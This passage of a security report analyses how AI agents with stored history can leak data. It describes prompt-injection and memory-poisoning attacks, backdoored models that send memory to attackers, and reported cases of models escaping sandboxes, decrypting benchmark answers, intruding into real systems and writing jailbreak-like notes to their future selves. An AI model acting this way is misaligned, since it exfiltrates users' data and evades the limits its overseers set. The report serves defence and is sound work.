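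The table leaves out one channel, the job's own disk. Monday's job could write rows there, and Tuesday's job could read them. Whether the rows may stay on the disk depends on which jobs will open it later, which nobody knows on Monday. The company knows by Tuesday, so it can check then.

Each channel in C needs a recipient as well as an address. In the Claude Cowork case, the user's and the attacker's accounts were at the same address, so a reviewer who listed that address as a single channel would have marked it as allowed.

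Siu, He and colleagues (2026) write such rules similarly in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, as a list of sources and the destinations that may receive their information. An agent breaks what they call data isolation when it sends information between two parties that the list doesn't connect. In their example, a cooking assistant stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to a different user in a later session. They add that benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, so they would never detect this leak.

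Siu and colleagues' condition applies to what an agent actually sends. Checking it requires tracing each piece of outgoing text back to its source, and they accept that a perfect way to do this may not exist. Exposure is easier to check because it only requires listing the data the agent can read and the channels it can send through, but it counts many transfers that will never happen.

Counting sensitive items one at a time can understate the exposure, because several harmless items may reveal something sensitive together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Only the three sessions together reveal that the user is going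 to counseling there on that date.

They built 288 artificial cases like this. In each one, they gave a small open model an ordinary follow-up task that didn't require the sensitive fact and told it not to volunteer private facts. With the full history in its prompt, the model stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts in 22.9% of cases. The rate was 0% with no history and ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% across six systems that store and retrieve selected memories. A complete list of the items in H would therefore have to include facts that a reader could infer from several entries, so nobody can write it when the first entry is saved.

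### How exposure grows with the number of jobs

Suppose a company runs 10 jobs a day in one container and keeps the container's history for 30 days. Each job leaves behind two sensitive items that later jobs can read. After 30 days, the history covers 300 jobs, including the current one, so a job can read up to 600 sensitive items, while someone who reviewed that job alone would count two.

Now assume that each job has a 0.1% chance of leaking everything it can read, independently of the others. In a fresh container, only one job can ever leak a given item, so the item's chance of leaking is 0.1%. In the shared container, 300 jobs can read the item before the company deletes it. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 74%. The chance that at least one does is

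1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

In this model, the company should expect 0.3 leaks per 300 jobs whether it uses a shared container or fresh ones. But a leak from the shared container contains 600 items, compared with two for a fresh container.

The 26% depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table keeps each job's average chance of a leak at 0.1% and changes the others.

| Assumption | Chance that a given item leaks |
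|---|---|
| Only one job can read the item | 0.1% |
| 300 jobs can read it, and they fail independently | 26% |
| The same, but each leak contains a random 1% of what the job can read | 0.3% |
| 300 jobs can read it, and a flaw gives each job a 10% chance of leaking during one 30-day period in a hundred, with no risk at other times | 2% |
| 300 jobs can read it, and either all of them leak or none do | 0.1% |

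The last two rows show the effect of correlated failures. Jobs that use the same model and settings will often share a weakness, so their failures probably aren't independent. If the average risk per job stays the same, correlation makes a given item less likely to ever leak, because the failures are concentrated in a few periods. During those periods, however, many jobs leak at once.

There is little data on how correlated such failures are. Anthropic's success rates for prompt injection, mentioned earlier, were about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts. These figures don't show whether the attempts were correlated. Independent attempts at exactly 0.1% would give 9.5% after 100, so the reported 5–6% might suggest correlation, but a rate that rounds to 0.1% could be between 0.05% and 0.15%, and independence would then give between 5% and 14%. The attackers also adapted their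 attempts as they went, which should raise the rate after 100 attempts.

One failure can also raise the risk for later jobs. Anthropic warns that if an injected instruction gets into a memory file or workspace, the agent loads it again each time it starts.

*It Takes Two* (2026) measures cumulative leakage directly, using a benchmark in which a model completes a series of tasks for one user while facts about that user accumulate. Whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on the task. After 48 tasks, a small open model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once. The match with the 26% above is a coincidence, but leakage grows for the same reason, since each new task is another chance to disclose an old fact. Additional training kept the figure below 5%, so the increase depends a lot on the model.

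### The argument and its premises

Exposure alone doesn't cause a leak. For stored history to leak, four things have to be true:

- A later job can read the history.
- That job has an open channel.
- Something triggers a transfer.
- The rules for the old data forbid a recipient that the new job can reach.

An agent's stored history is exposed when the agent can read it, a channel for sending data out is open, and stricter rules apply to the old data. A trigger then turns that exposure into a leak. The open channel is hard to dispute, because even an agent without network access has to call its model provider and hand over its output. Each of the other premises faces a common objection.

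#### "It's all one user's data"

If everything in the history belongs to the person running the new job, there is sometimes nobody to protect it from. For example, a developer who works alone on public code may have no old data with stricter rules than the new job's. In that case, the exposure is zero however long the history is.

But the rules depend on who receives the data, and many different rules can apply to one user's data. The employee in the example may read the customer records on both days, but the owner of the documentation site may not read them on either. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that serves a single medical practice. It stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and, months later, uses them in a reply to another patient who asks about medication. The practice could hold all of the notes, but it was not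 entitled to send one patient's details to another.

The history may also come from several users. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarizes the notes and reveals the first member's unpublished research.

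#### "The agent has no reason to look"

In any one job, such as Tuesday's work on a software library, the agent probably won't open an old transcript of customer records. But the transcript could still end up in the prompt, because many memory systems search the history themselves and add whatever seems relevant.

The old data may also be useful for the new job. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1. On day 4 the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast to write the report. Agents sometimes search for useful material without being asked. Anthropic has seen its models go through a repository's commit history to find the answers to a coding test.

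*HEAMS* (2026) compares a model with and without memory on 729 tasks, each of which allows the model to share some stored facts and not others. Without memory, the model disclosed 1.2% of the disallowed facts. With the history in its prompt or in one of four memory systems, it disclosed between 35% and 53%. A rule that the model should recall only what the task needed cut the 35% figure to 17%. But removing the memory altogether reduced the share of helpful answers from 95% with the full history to 34%.

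Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the problem gets worse as history builds up. When they ran an email agent on one Enron employee's mailbox, violations rose over time both with memory and without it. The company was approaching collapse, and the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze it at different lengths and gave the agent the same 40 requests each time. They counted a violation only if the agent responded safely to the same request without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

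For most memory designs, violations increased as the history grew, even though nobody was attacking the agent. In two simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30–50%, while one that favored recent material stayed at about 10–20%. These rates don't estimate how often violations happen in practice, because the researchers picked requests that tended to cause trouble. The rates also include some errors that weren't leaks, such as promises the agent had no authority to make.

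In a second experiment, coding agents worked on tasks that could expose a password, and only the amount of unrelated history in memory varied. The agents exposed the password more often as the unrelated history grew. If this holds more generally, a job's chance of a leak rises as history builds up in the container, whereas the calculation above assumed it was constant.

#### "The history is soon deleted"

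A 30-day retention period doesn't stop Tuesday's job from reading what Monday's job stored, because the two start only a day apart. A shorter period would reduce the number of jobs that can read each item. But some history has no time limit, including Claude Code's memory notes and the memory that GitHub Agentic Workflows saves in a branch of the repository. As Yang and colleagues point out, deleting a record also doesn't erase what a recipient has already learned from it.

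Deletion may also be incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave fictional personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, deleted the memories and chats, then tried to recover the details. Deletion greatly reduced what they could recover, but all five products still revealed some details, including some about health. Users would also struggle to check whether deletion had worked, because the memory they could view showed about 20% less than the products had stored. These memories were on the providers' own systems, and deleting a file from a container may work better. Still, the result is a good reason for a company to test whether deletion worked before treating the old data as gone.

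### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives a quick test for whether an attacker could steal data through an agent. An agent is in danger if it has all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out.

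Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took. But a vendor can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, and Willison thinks those users should avoid the combination entirely. His advice holds even with products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because that rate is too low for web security.

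In the definition of exposure, private data corresponds to the sensitive items in D and H, external communication corresponds to the channels in C that reach outsiders, and untrusted content is one kind of trigger. The trifecta is easier to apply than the full definition because nobody has to write down which pairs the rules forbid. But it covers only theft, and the agents that posted internal screenshots to public repositories needed no attacker, only private data and a way to publish it.

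### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. It labels three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties "within a session". An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. [C] is broader than Willison's third property because it also covers actions such as deleting a file.

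Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no real inbox, or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

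Meta notes that the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. It also notes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### Three properties in separate sessions

On Monday, the agent works with customer rows, which are private data [B]. On Tuesday, it reads a web page [A] and has network access [C]. A reviewer who looks only at the data that came with each job will find at most two properties in either one. But an instruction in the web page could make the agent send Monday's customer rows, which are still in its history, to an attacker.

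Whether this breaks Meta's rule depends on how one reads the rule. Meta describes a new session as one "with a fresh context window", meaning the model starts without the earlier conversation. Tuesday's session fits that description even though Monday's transcript is still on the disk. But [B] covers any private data the agent can access, and on Tuesday the agent can open the transcript. On that reading, Tuesday's session has all three properties and needs supervision.

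The second reading fits the rest of the text better. In another example, a research assistant that browses the web, Meta recommends a sandbox "without preloaded session data", so it considered leftover data in at least that case. But the post has no instruction to clear or check the disk, memory files or caches when a new session starts. A developer could follow its definition of a new session exactly and still leave Monday's transcript in place.

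The untrusted content can also come first. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) studies attacks in which an email plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory. The instruction does nothing until a later session, when the user mentions something private, such as their income. The agent then emails that information to the attacker. The agent in the study could read and send email the whole time, so Meta's rule would have required supervision anyway. But if a developer had used one session to read email and another to discuss finances and send messages, the instruction would still have reached the second session through any memory they shared. To catch this, the developer would have to count untrusted text in the history as [A].

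Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, build the Rule of Two into a proposed system that grants an agent permissions for a limited time. They make the properties "sticky". Once an agent has had access to private data, the session keeps that property, [B], until it ends, even if the agent gives up the access, because the data may still be in the model's context. They acknowledge that this assumes the session's context, memory and caches all disappear when it ends, which is false for an agent that keeps its history.

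The properties could instead stay with the data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it, blocking any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorized destination, and keeping the marks across sessions. Monday's rows would still be marked on Tuesday. The difficult part would be keeping the mark after the model summarizes or rewords the rows.

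### The Chinese Wall model

Financial firms faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, because an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans shouldn't advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the firms' practice into a formal model in which what people have already read limits what they may do next.

The model sorts companies into classes of competitors, such as banks and oil companies. A new analyst can open any company's files. Once the analyst has read Oil Company A's files, the system refuses access to Oil Company B's, but the analyst can still choose any one bank. To enforce this, the system keeps a table of who has read what.

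A second rule prevents leaks through shared files. Suppose one analyst works for Oil Company A and a bank, while another works for Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read it there, even though neither has opened a forbidden file. The model therefore stops people from writing to one company's files if they can read another company's confidential data. The disk that Monday's and Tuesday's jobs share can leak data in the same way as the bank's files.

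Brewer and Nash also insisted that the table track each human user, not each combination of a user and a running program. Otherwise, an analyst could read the files of two competitors by opening them in different programs. A rule that resets with every agent session has the same weakness, because the company can get around it by accident when it starts a new session.

Not all conflicts fit into classes. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), which checks the model with proof software, recounts Lin's objection, raised in the same year as the original paper, that two readers may each have a conflict of interest with an author but not with each other. The definition of exposure avoids this problem because it uses a list of forbidden pairs, which don't have to form classes.

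More seriously, the model is too strict for everyday work. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, showed that an analyst who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything. Under such a rule, the agent could never again send anything to a public website after Monday's job.

Sandhu's solution was to separate people from the programs they run. A firm has to trust its analysts, because they could leak secrets by telephone. The computer only has to stop a malicious program from leaking data without the analyst's knowledge. In Sandhu's version, an analyst's overall record still grows with each company, but the analyst picks a label, such as "Bank A" or "public", at the start of each session. Programs in that session can read only files that the label covers, and can't write what they read into files with a lower label, so the same person can work on bank files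 in the morning and write something public in the afternoon.

Labeling each session by the data it handles suits agents well. Monday's session would run with the label "customer records", and its transcript would get the same label. Tuesday's session would run as "public", so it could use the network but couldn't open Monday's transcript. The company wouldn't have to delete anything, and a later job on customer records could still use Monday's work.

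The label would also cover everything else Monday's agent wrote, including harmless notes on how to install a tool. Tuesday's agent couldn't read those until someone had checked them and relabeled them public. Brewer and Nash similarly let information move freely once someone has disguised which company it came from. They assumed this was possible and set aside the problem of readers inferring the source. An agent's notes are harder to clear, because the checker would have to consider what each one reveals when combined with every other note a public job can read.

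## What causes an agent to send stored data out

Exposed data leaks only when something causes the agent to send it out, and there are four kinds of cause. A web page or file the agent reads may contain an attacker's instruction. The user may unknowingly pass on a harmful instruction. Someone may have trained the model to leak data. The model may also overstep its task unprompted.

Stored history adds data in all four cases, because it increases what the agent can send. Sometimes it also adds the trigger.

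| Cause | Usual trigger | What stored history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | An instruction in a page, file or message that the agent reads | Data, and a trigger if an earlier session saved the instruction |
| A harmful instruction from the user | A prompt that the user enters in good faith | Data, and a trigger if a later session reloads the prompt |
| A compromised model | An ordinary question that sets off behavior someone trained into the model | Data, and possibly a trigger if old text contains the same words |
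| A model that oversteps its task | An obstacle in the job | Both, because an old login or note can offer a way around the obstacle |

The lethal trifecta requires untrusted content, so a check based on it can miss the last two causes.

### Hostile content

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) measured how often a malicious web page could make an agent send out a secret. Many assistants automatically fetch any web address that a user mentions and put the page's title, description and text into the model's prompt. In such a page, the researchers put an instruction, disguised as a routine connection check, to contact an outside address and include the user's secret key in the request. The user had only asked for a summary of the page.

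The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model that the researchers ran on their own machines. They put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives about 89%). This included 238 of the 240 runs with a single request and 185 of the 240 runs that split the secret. In 120 other runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless-looking summary, and only the network traffic revealed the attack. A safety check on the agent's final reply would have missed these attacks.

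The 88% includes every run in which a request reached the attacker's server, whether or not the request contained the secret. This makes little difference for the single-request attacks, because the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. The figures for the split attacks are less reliable. Lan and colleagues report sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of those runs, but in the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, because the first three requests include the first request.

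The table shows how defenses performed against one version of the attack, with the instruction in the page's body and the secret in a single request. Each row covers 30 runs.

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A rule in the standing instructions against obeying web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
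| Both the rule and the tags | 57% | 57% |
| An allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| A filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| A filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking strings in the address | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

A rule telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages helped somewhat. The tags alone didn't help, and adding them to the rule cut leaks from 20 to 17, which could easily be chance. The allowlist blocked every attempt because it didn't depend on the model's judgment, but the researchers had deliberately picked an attacker's domain that no sensible allowlist would include. In the Claude Cowork case, the attacker used a permitted address, so the allowlist let the files through.

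The results for the three filters are harder to interpret. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing the word "collect", which the study's attack requests used, but a real attacker could choose a different word. The other two filters act only after the model has written a request, yet the agent wrote far fewer requests when they were on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter checks for them, but they don't explain how information about the filter would reach the model. Some other difference between the runs may explain the drop.

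The 88% figure comes from a weak model with minimal standing instructions, which favored the attacker. Larger models from the main developers resist such attacks much better in tests. But Lan and colleagues argue that the risk might be higher for larger models, because a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow injected ones. They tested only one small model, so they couldn't check this.

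For stored history, the more important limitation is that the experiment's secret was already in the prompt. In the Tuesday example, the customer rows are on disk, so an attacker's instruction would have to make the agent find and open the transcript before sending anything. The split attacks succeeded less often, which suggests that a small model often fails when an attack has more steps. The experiment is therefore a closer match for memory notes, which the harness automatically loads into the prompt, than for old transcripts.

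### A harmful instruction from the user

In a phishing exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, an emailed prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Each time, Claude had to read the file containing the credentials, encode its contents and then send them, so having to open a file first did not prevent the leak.

The employee did not intend to leak anything. Anthropic's engineers say a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. They conclude that only limits on files and network connections can reliably stop this kind of attack, because the model cannot tell that the user doesn't want what they just asked for.

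In this case, stored history mainly gives the agent more data to send. A credential file typically holds a saved login, but a similar prompt could have made the agent send old transcripts or memory notes. Users may not know what those files contain, so even those who read the prompt carefully could underestimate what the agent would send. The harmful prompt also stays in the history, so it is still part of the conversation if the user resumes the session the next day.

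An agent can also follow instructions in text that the user pasted only as material to read. For example, a user may paste a customer's email and ask for a summary, and the email may contain a line addressed to the model. That line arrives in the user's own message, which usually contains the instructions the model should follow. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists this among the problems that developers may notice with the model, and recommends marking pasted text as such.

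### How often injections succeed

The exercise's 96% came from repeating one prompt. The lower rates mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100, are averages over many attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If one attack in a thousand always worked and the rest never did, the average would be 0.1%, but an attacker who had found the one that worked would succeed every time.

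Newer figures show how much the rate depends on the attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic published the results of several tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and safety.

| Test | Attacks | Success rate | Success rate with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
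| Coding | Automated attacker that adapts to the tests | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen | Automated attacker that adapts to the tests | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

In the coding and screen tests, the added safeguards were probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. The browsing test also used a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

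Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Fable 5.1 did well against them, even compared with Anthropic's own Opus 5, which failed in 4.8% of cases within 15 attempts. The best model from another developer failed in 9.2%, and most failed in between 24% and 53%. But these attacks were fixed in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had also saturated commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find stronger attacks.

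The stronger coding attacker found at least one successful attack in 38 of 40 scenarios. It had trained on those same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers these conditions highly permissive, since a real attacker usually can't practice on the target and risks detection with every failed attempt.

All the successful attacks in that test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products hand requests to it when a classifier suspects that they involve cyberattacks, and this happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The high rate still matters to users because the products hand off requests in the same way, so a company that has checked one model's safety record may be relying on another model for part of a job.

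The same tests give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 but 19% against Sonnet 5, a smaller model. However, Opus 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 when the models operated a computer's screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some situations.

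Each of these percentages assumes that the agent has met an attack, so none of them is the chance that a given job leaks. If one job in a hundred met an attack and 1% of attacks succeeded, the chance per job would be one in ten thousand. Companies rarely know what share of their jobs meet an attack. That share also depends on how much effort an attack takes, which can be very little. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes, without choosing a target or knowing what each agent has stored.

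### A compromised model

An agent can also leak data because someone trained its model to do so. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built models with a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that stays inactive until certain input sets it off. They imagine an attacker who takes an open model, trains it further and publishes it as a specialist assistant, such as one for people who stream video games. Users download the model and connect it to tools for searching the web and reading session memory, which holds details such as their name, location and past conversations. When a question contains the attacker's chosen words, such as the name of a popular streaming program, the model answers the question but also reads the memory and sends what it finds to the attacker's server.

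Zhang and Pei trained backdoors into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They designed triggers for three groups of users: streamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. In each setup, they asked 1,000 questions containing a trigger. They counted a success only if the model called the memory tool and then made a request to the attacker's address. All the user data was invented.

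The backdoor worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of these questions. On 5,000 ordinary questions, it was activated by mistake about 1% of the time with one-word triggers and at most 0.3% of the time with longer ones. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a user who tried the model before adopting it would probably notice nothing wrong.

These rates apply after the attacker has persuaded someone to install the model and give it both tools. They don't measure how many published models contain such a backdoor. The danger is mainly to people who run downloaded models, because a stranger may have retrained a model and uploaded it under an attractive name. A company that uses a major developer's hosted model avoids that risk, but still has to trust the developer.

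Zhang and Pei also estimate how much a backdoored model could collect over a longer conversation, in which the attacker's server returns text that leads the user to reveal more. With a cooperative user, they expect the model to send about eight of ten personal details within five turns. They calculated this from the success rates of the separate steps and did not run the full conversations. If the user had only a 25% chance of continuing to cooperate at each turn, their estimate would drop below one detail.

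Stored history is the attacker's main target in this design. A model with the same backdoor but no memory could send only what the user said in the current conversation. Filters that scan incoming pages for hostile instructions don't prevent the theft, because the instruction is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The agent's history might also contain the attacker's words that trigger the backdoor. If those words appear earlier in a conversation, they can trigger it again even when the user's latest message doesn't contain them. A memory note such as "the user streams with this program" might do the same in every session that loads it, though Zhang and Pei did not test this.

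### A model that oversteps its task

The agents that posted internal screenshots to public repositories were trying to prove that their fixes worked. No attacker or backdoored model was involved. Anthropic's engineers have seen similar persistence in their own models. For example, one model escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and another identified the benchmark it was taking so that it could decrypt the answers.

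Better models don't necessarily reduce this risk. In the engineers' experience, stronger models misread situations and make obvious mistakes less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a more serious kind of overstepping. The company reviewed its test transcripts and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The incidents show that a model can treat a real system as part of its assignment, but they don't indicate how often an agent would overstep in office work, because cybersecurity tests ask models to attack things. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How three OpenAI agent collectives formed and fell over three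 months* (2026) recounts another case from that year, in which runs of OpenAI models that were meant to be separate exchanged information through a shared package store.

Stored history can supply both the data that leaks and the reason the agent sends it. Suppose the documentation site on Tuesday asks for a login before it shows the full list of changes. In an empty container, the agent would probably report that it couldn't get in, but in Monday's container it might search the disk for a password, find the one for the customer database in the transcript and try it on the site. The site's owner would then have the company's database password, even though no one asked the agent to send it.

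In the experiment described earlier, coding agents exposed a password more often as unrelated history grew. This suggests that the effect can occur even when the old data isn't useful. A model may be worse at keeping track of what it shouldn't reveal when its context contains more material.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one, catches about 83% of overeager behaviors before they happen, so about one in six would still get through. The figure covers all kinds of overeager behavior, most of which probably doesn't involve leaking data.

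### Instructions saved for a later session

An attacker's instruction doesn't have to work in the session that first reads it. Suppose the documentation page on Tuesday contains a hidden line saying that, under the project's conventions, agents should send a copy of every customer file to a certain address. The attack could then proceed as follows:

1. Tuesday's agent reads the page and writes the false convention into its memory notes, next to some real ones.
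2. Tuesday's session ends without a leak, because the job involved no customer file.
3. On Thursday, the company starts a new job on a customer file, and the harness loads the notes into the prompt.
4. The model follows the convention and sends the file.

Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and someone reviewing either job alone would miss it. The delayed email attack in the memory research mentioned earlier works the same way. The user triggers it by talking about personal finances.

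Memory poisoning is harder than ordinary prompt injection in one respect, because the model has to save the attacker's instruction in one session and follow it in a later one. But once the instruction is saved, the attacker needs no further access, since every session that loads it is another attempt. These attempts aren't independent, because the same model is likely to respond to the same text in a similar way. An instruction that has had no effect for weeks could still work if the model changes or the agent is given a different kind of job.

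The saved instruction also no longer shows where it came from. A safeguard that inspects web pages could have caught it on Tuesday, but on Thursday the agent reads the same words in its own notes. Anthropic describes a similar problem in systems where one agent reads untrusted material and reports to another. If the second agent trusts the report because another agent wrote it, it may give an attacker's instruction more authority than it would have given the original material.

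An agent may also write harmful instructions for its successors without an attacker's involvement. When a conversation gets too long, some systems have the model summarize it and continue from the summary. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found models in training adding unauthorized instructions to these summaries. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model ignore its rules. At least one of the instructions changed the behavior of the model that continued the task. The rate can't be calculated without the total number of summaries, and the findings come from training, not a product in use. Still, they show that checking outside content isn't enough, because the agent's own writing can contain the trigger.

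Even a failed injection can stay in the history. If an agent reads a malicious page and ignores the instruction, its transcript still contains the text, and a later agent searching old transcripts for something else may read the instruction and follow it. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would alert them if an agent picked up the prompt. A company that investigates an attack may therefore create new copies of the malicious prompt in its tickets, chat messages and reports.

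Some stored files can cause a command to run without the model choosing to run it. Claude Code lets a project's settings define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that a hook placed in a repository by an attacker could run as soon as a developer opened the project, before Claude Code had asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer. The fix protects someone who opens a stranger's repository for the first time, but it gives less protection in folders the developer already trusts, which usually include the agent's workspace.

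Anthropic expects that more systems will need to scan saved material when a session starts. This is harder than scanning web pages for obvious attacks, because a saved instruction to send reports to a certain address could be an attacker's or part of the company's actual procedure, and the wording may be identical.

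## Limiting where an agent can connect

A company can rarely rule out everything that might trigger a leak, but it can limit what the agent can reach. A blocked connection fails whether a web page, a user, a backdoor or the model's persistence led the agent to try it. The table lists five settings, from strictest to loosest. Under all five, data can still leak through the call to the model provider, the job's output and any files that other jobs can open.

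| Setting | Work it prevents | Network channels it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Reading live web pages and installing new software | None |
| Network during setup only | Looking things up or installing software once the agent has started | Any site, while the setup script runs |
| Local copies of packages | Reading live web pages and installing software that nobody has copied | The company's own package server |
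| Allowlist | Using sites that nobody listed | Every listed site, and often name lookups |
| Open access with a blocklist | Very little | Nearly the whole internet |

### From no network to open access

Monday's job didn't need network access, because everything it needed was in the customer file. Many jobs on existing files can also run without it, as long as the container already has the right software.

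Operators should test that the network is off. Willison (2026) writes that in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The intrusions occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone could have caught the mistake by trying to fetch a web page from inside the container.

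Hosted tools may also keep working after the container loses network access. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, web search and page fetching run on Anthropic's servers. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* says the "limited" network mode applies the container's allowlist to both tools. With an empty list, neither tool returns anything. But Anthropic describes the limit on searches as leaving out results, so the query itself may still reach the search service. If a company runs the containers on its own machines, the company's network settings don't limit these tools, so it has to restrict them separately.

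With setup-only access, a script installs software before the agent starts, and then the network closes. The agent can't install anything the script's author forgot. Setup can also leak data, because many packages run code during installation, and a malicious one could read any file in the container and send it out while the network is open. In a container kept from Monday, that would include the transcript. The company can avoid this by running the setup in an empty container and attaching the stored history after the network closes.

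The hosting company Vercel lets operators change the network rules while its sandbox is running. Vercel suggests opening the network to install software, closing it before untrusted code runs, and reopening it to send results once a user approves. Anything the agent has read by then could leave with the results, so the user needs to check them before approving.

Local copies of packages let an agent install software without contacting an outside site. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends copying only the packages the agent needs to an internal server, and running local imitations of any outside services that its tests call. OpenHands, which sells software for running coding agents, acknowledges that someone then has to keep the copies and imitations up to date.

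The same approach would work for Tuesday's job. An employee could download the documentation page and put it in the container, and the agent could then list the changes with the network off. The page might still contain a malicious instruction, but the agent would have no network connection to carry it out.

At the other extreme, the "unrestricted" mode of Claude Managed Agents lets an agent connect to any site that isn't on a general safety blocklist. A blocklist does little against exfiltration, because an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on any list yet. Anthropic recommends this mode only for agents that must reach sites nobody can list in advance, and advises operators to keep secrets and sensitive files out of the container. Leaving old transcripts in the container probably goes against that advice.

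### One request through GitHub's firewall

An allowlist needs something to enforce it. GitHub built its Agent Workflow Firewall for agents that run in its automation service. To explain it, GitHub gives the example of an issue with a malicious comment that tells the agent to send an access token to evil.com. In the version from February 2026, the firewall would handle the request as follows:

1. Before the job starts, the firewall creates a private network with two containers. One runs the agent, and the other runs Squid, a program that acts as the egress proxy.
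2. The agent runs a command that tries to connect to evil.com. Network rules in the agent's container change the connection's destination to Squid.
3. Squid reads the name of the site. On an encrypted connection, it can find the name in the opening message, which isn't encrypted.
4. Squid checks the name against a blocklist and then an allowlist. This order lets an operator permit a domain but block one part of it.
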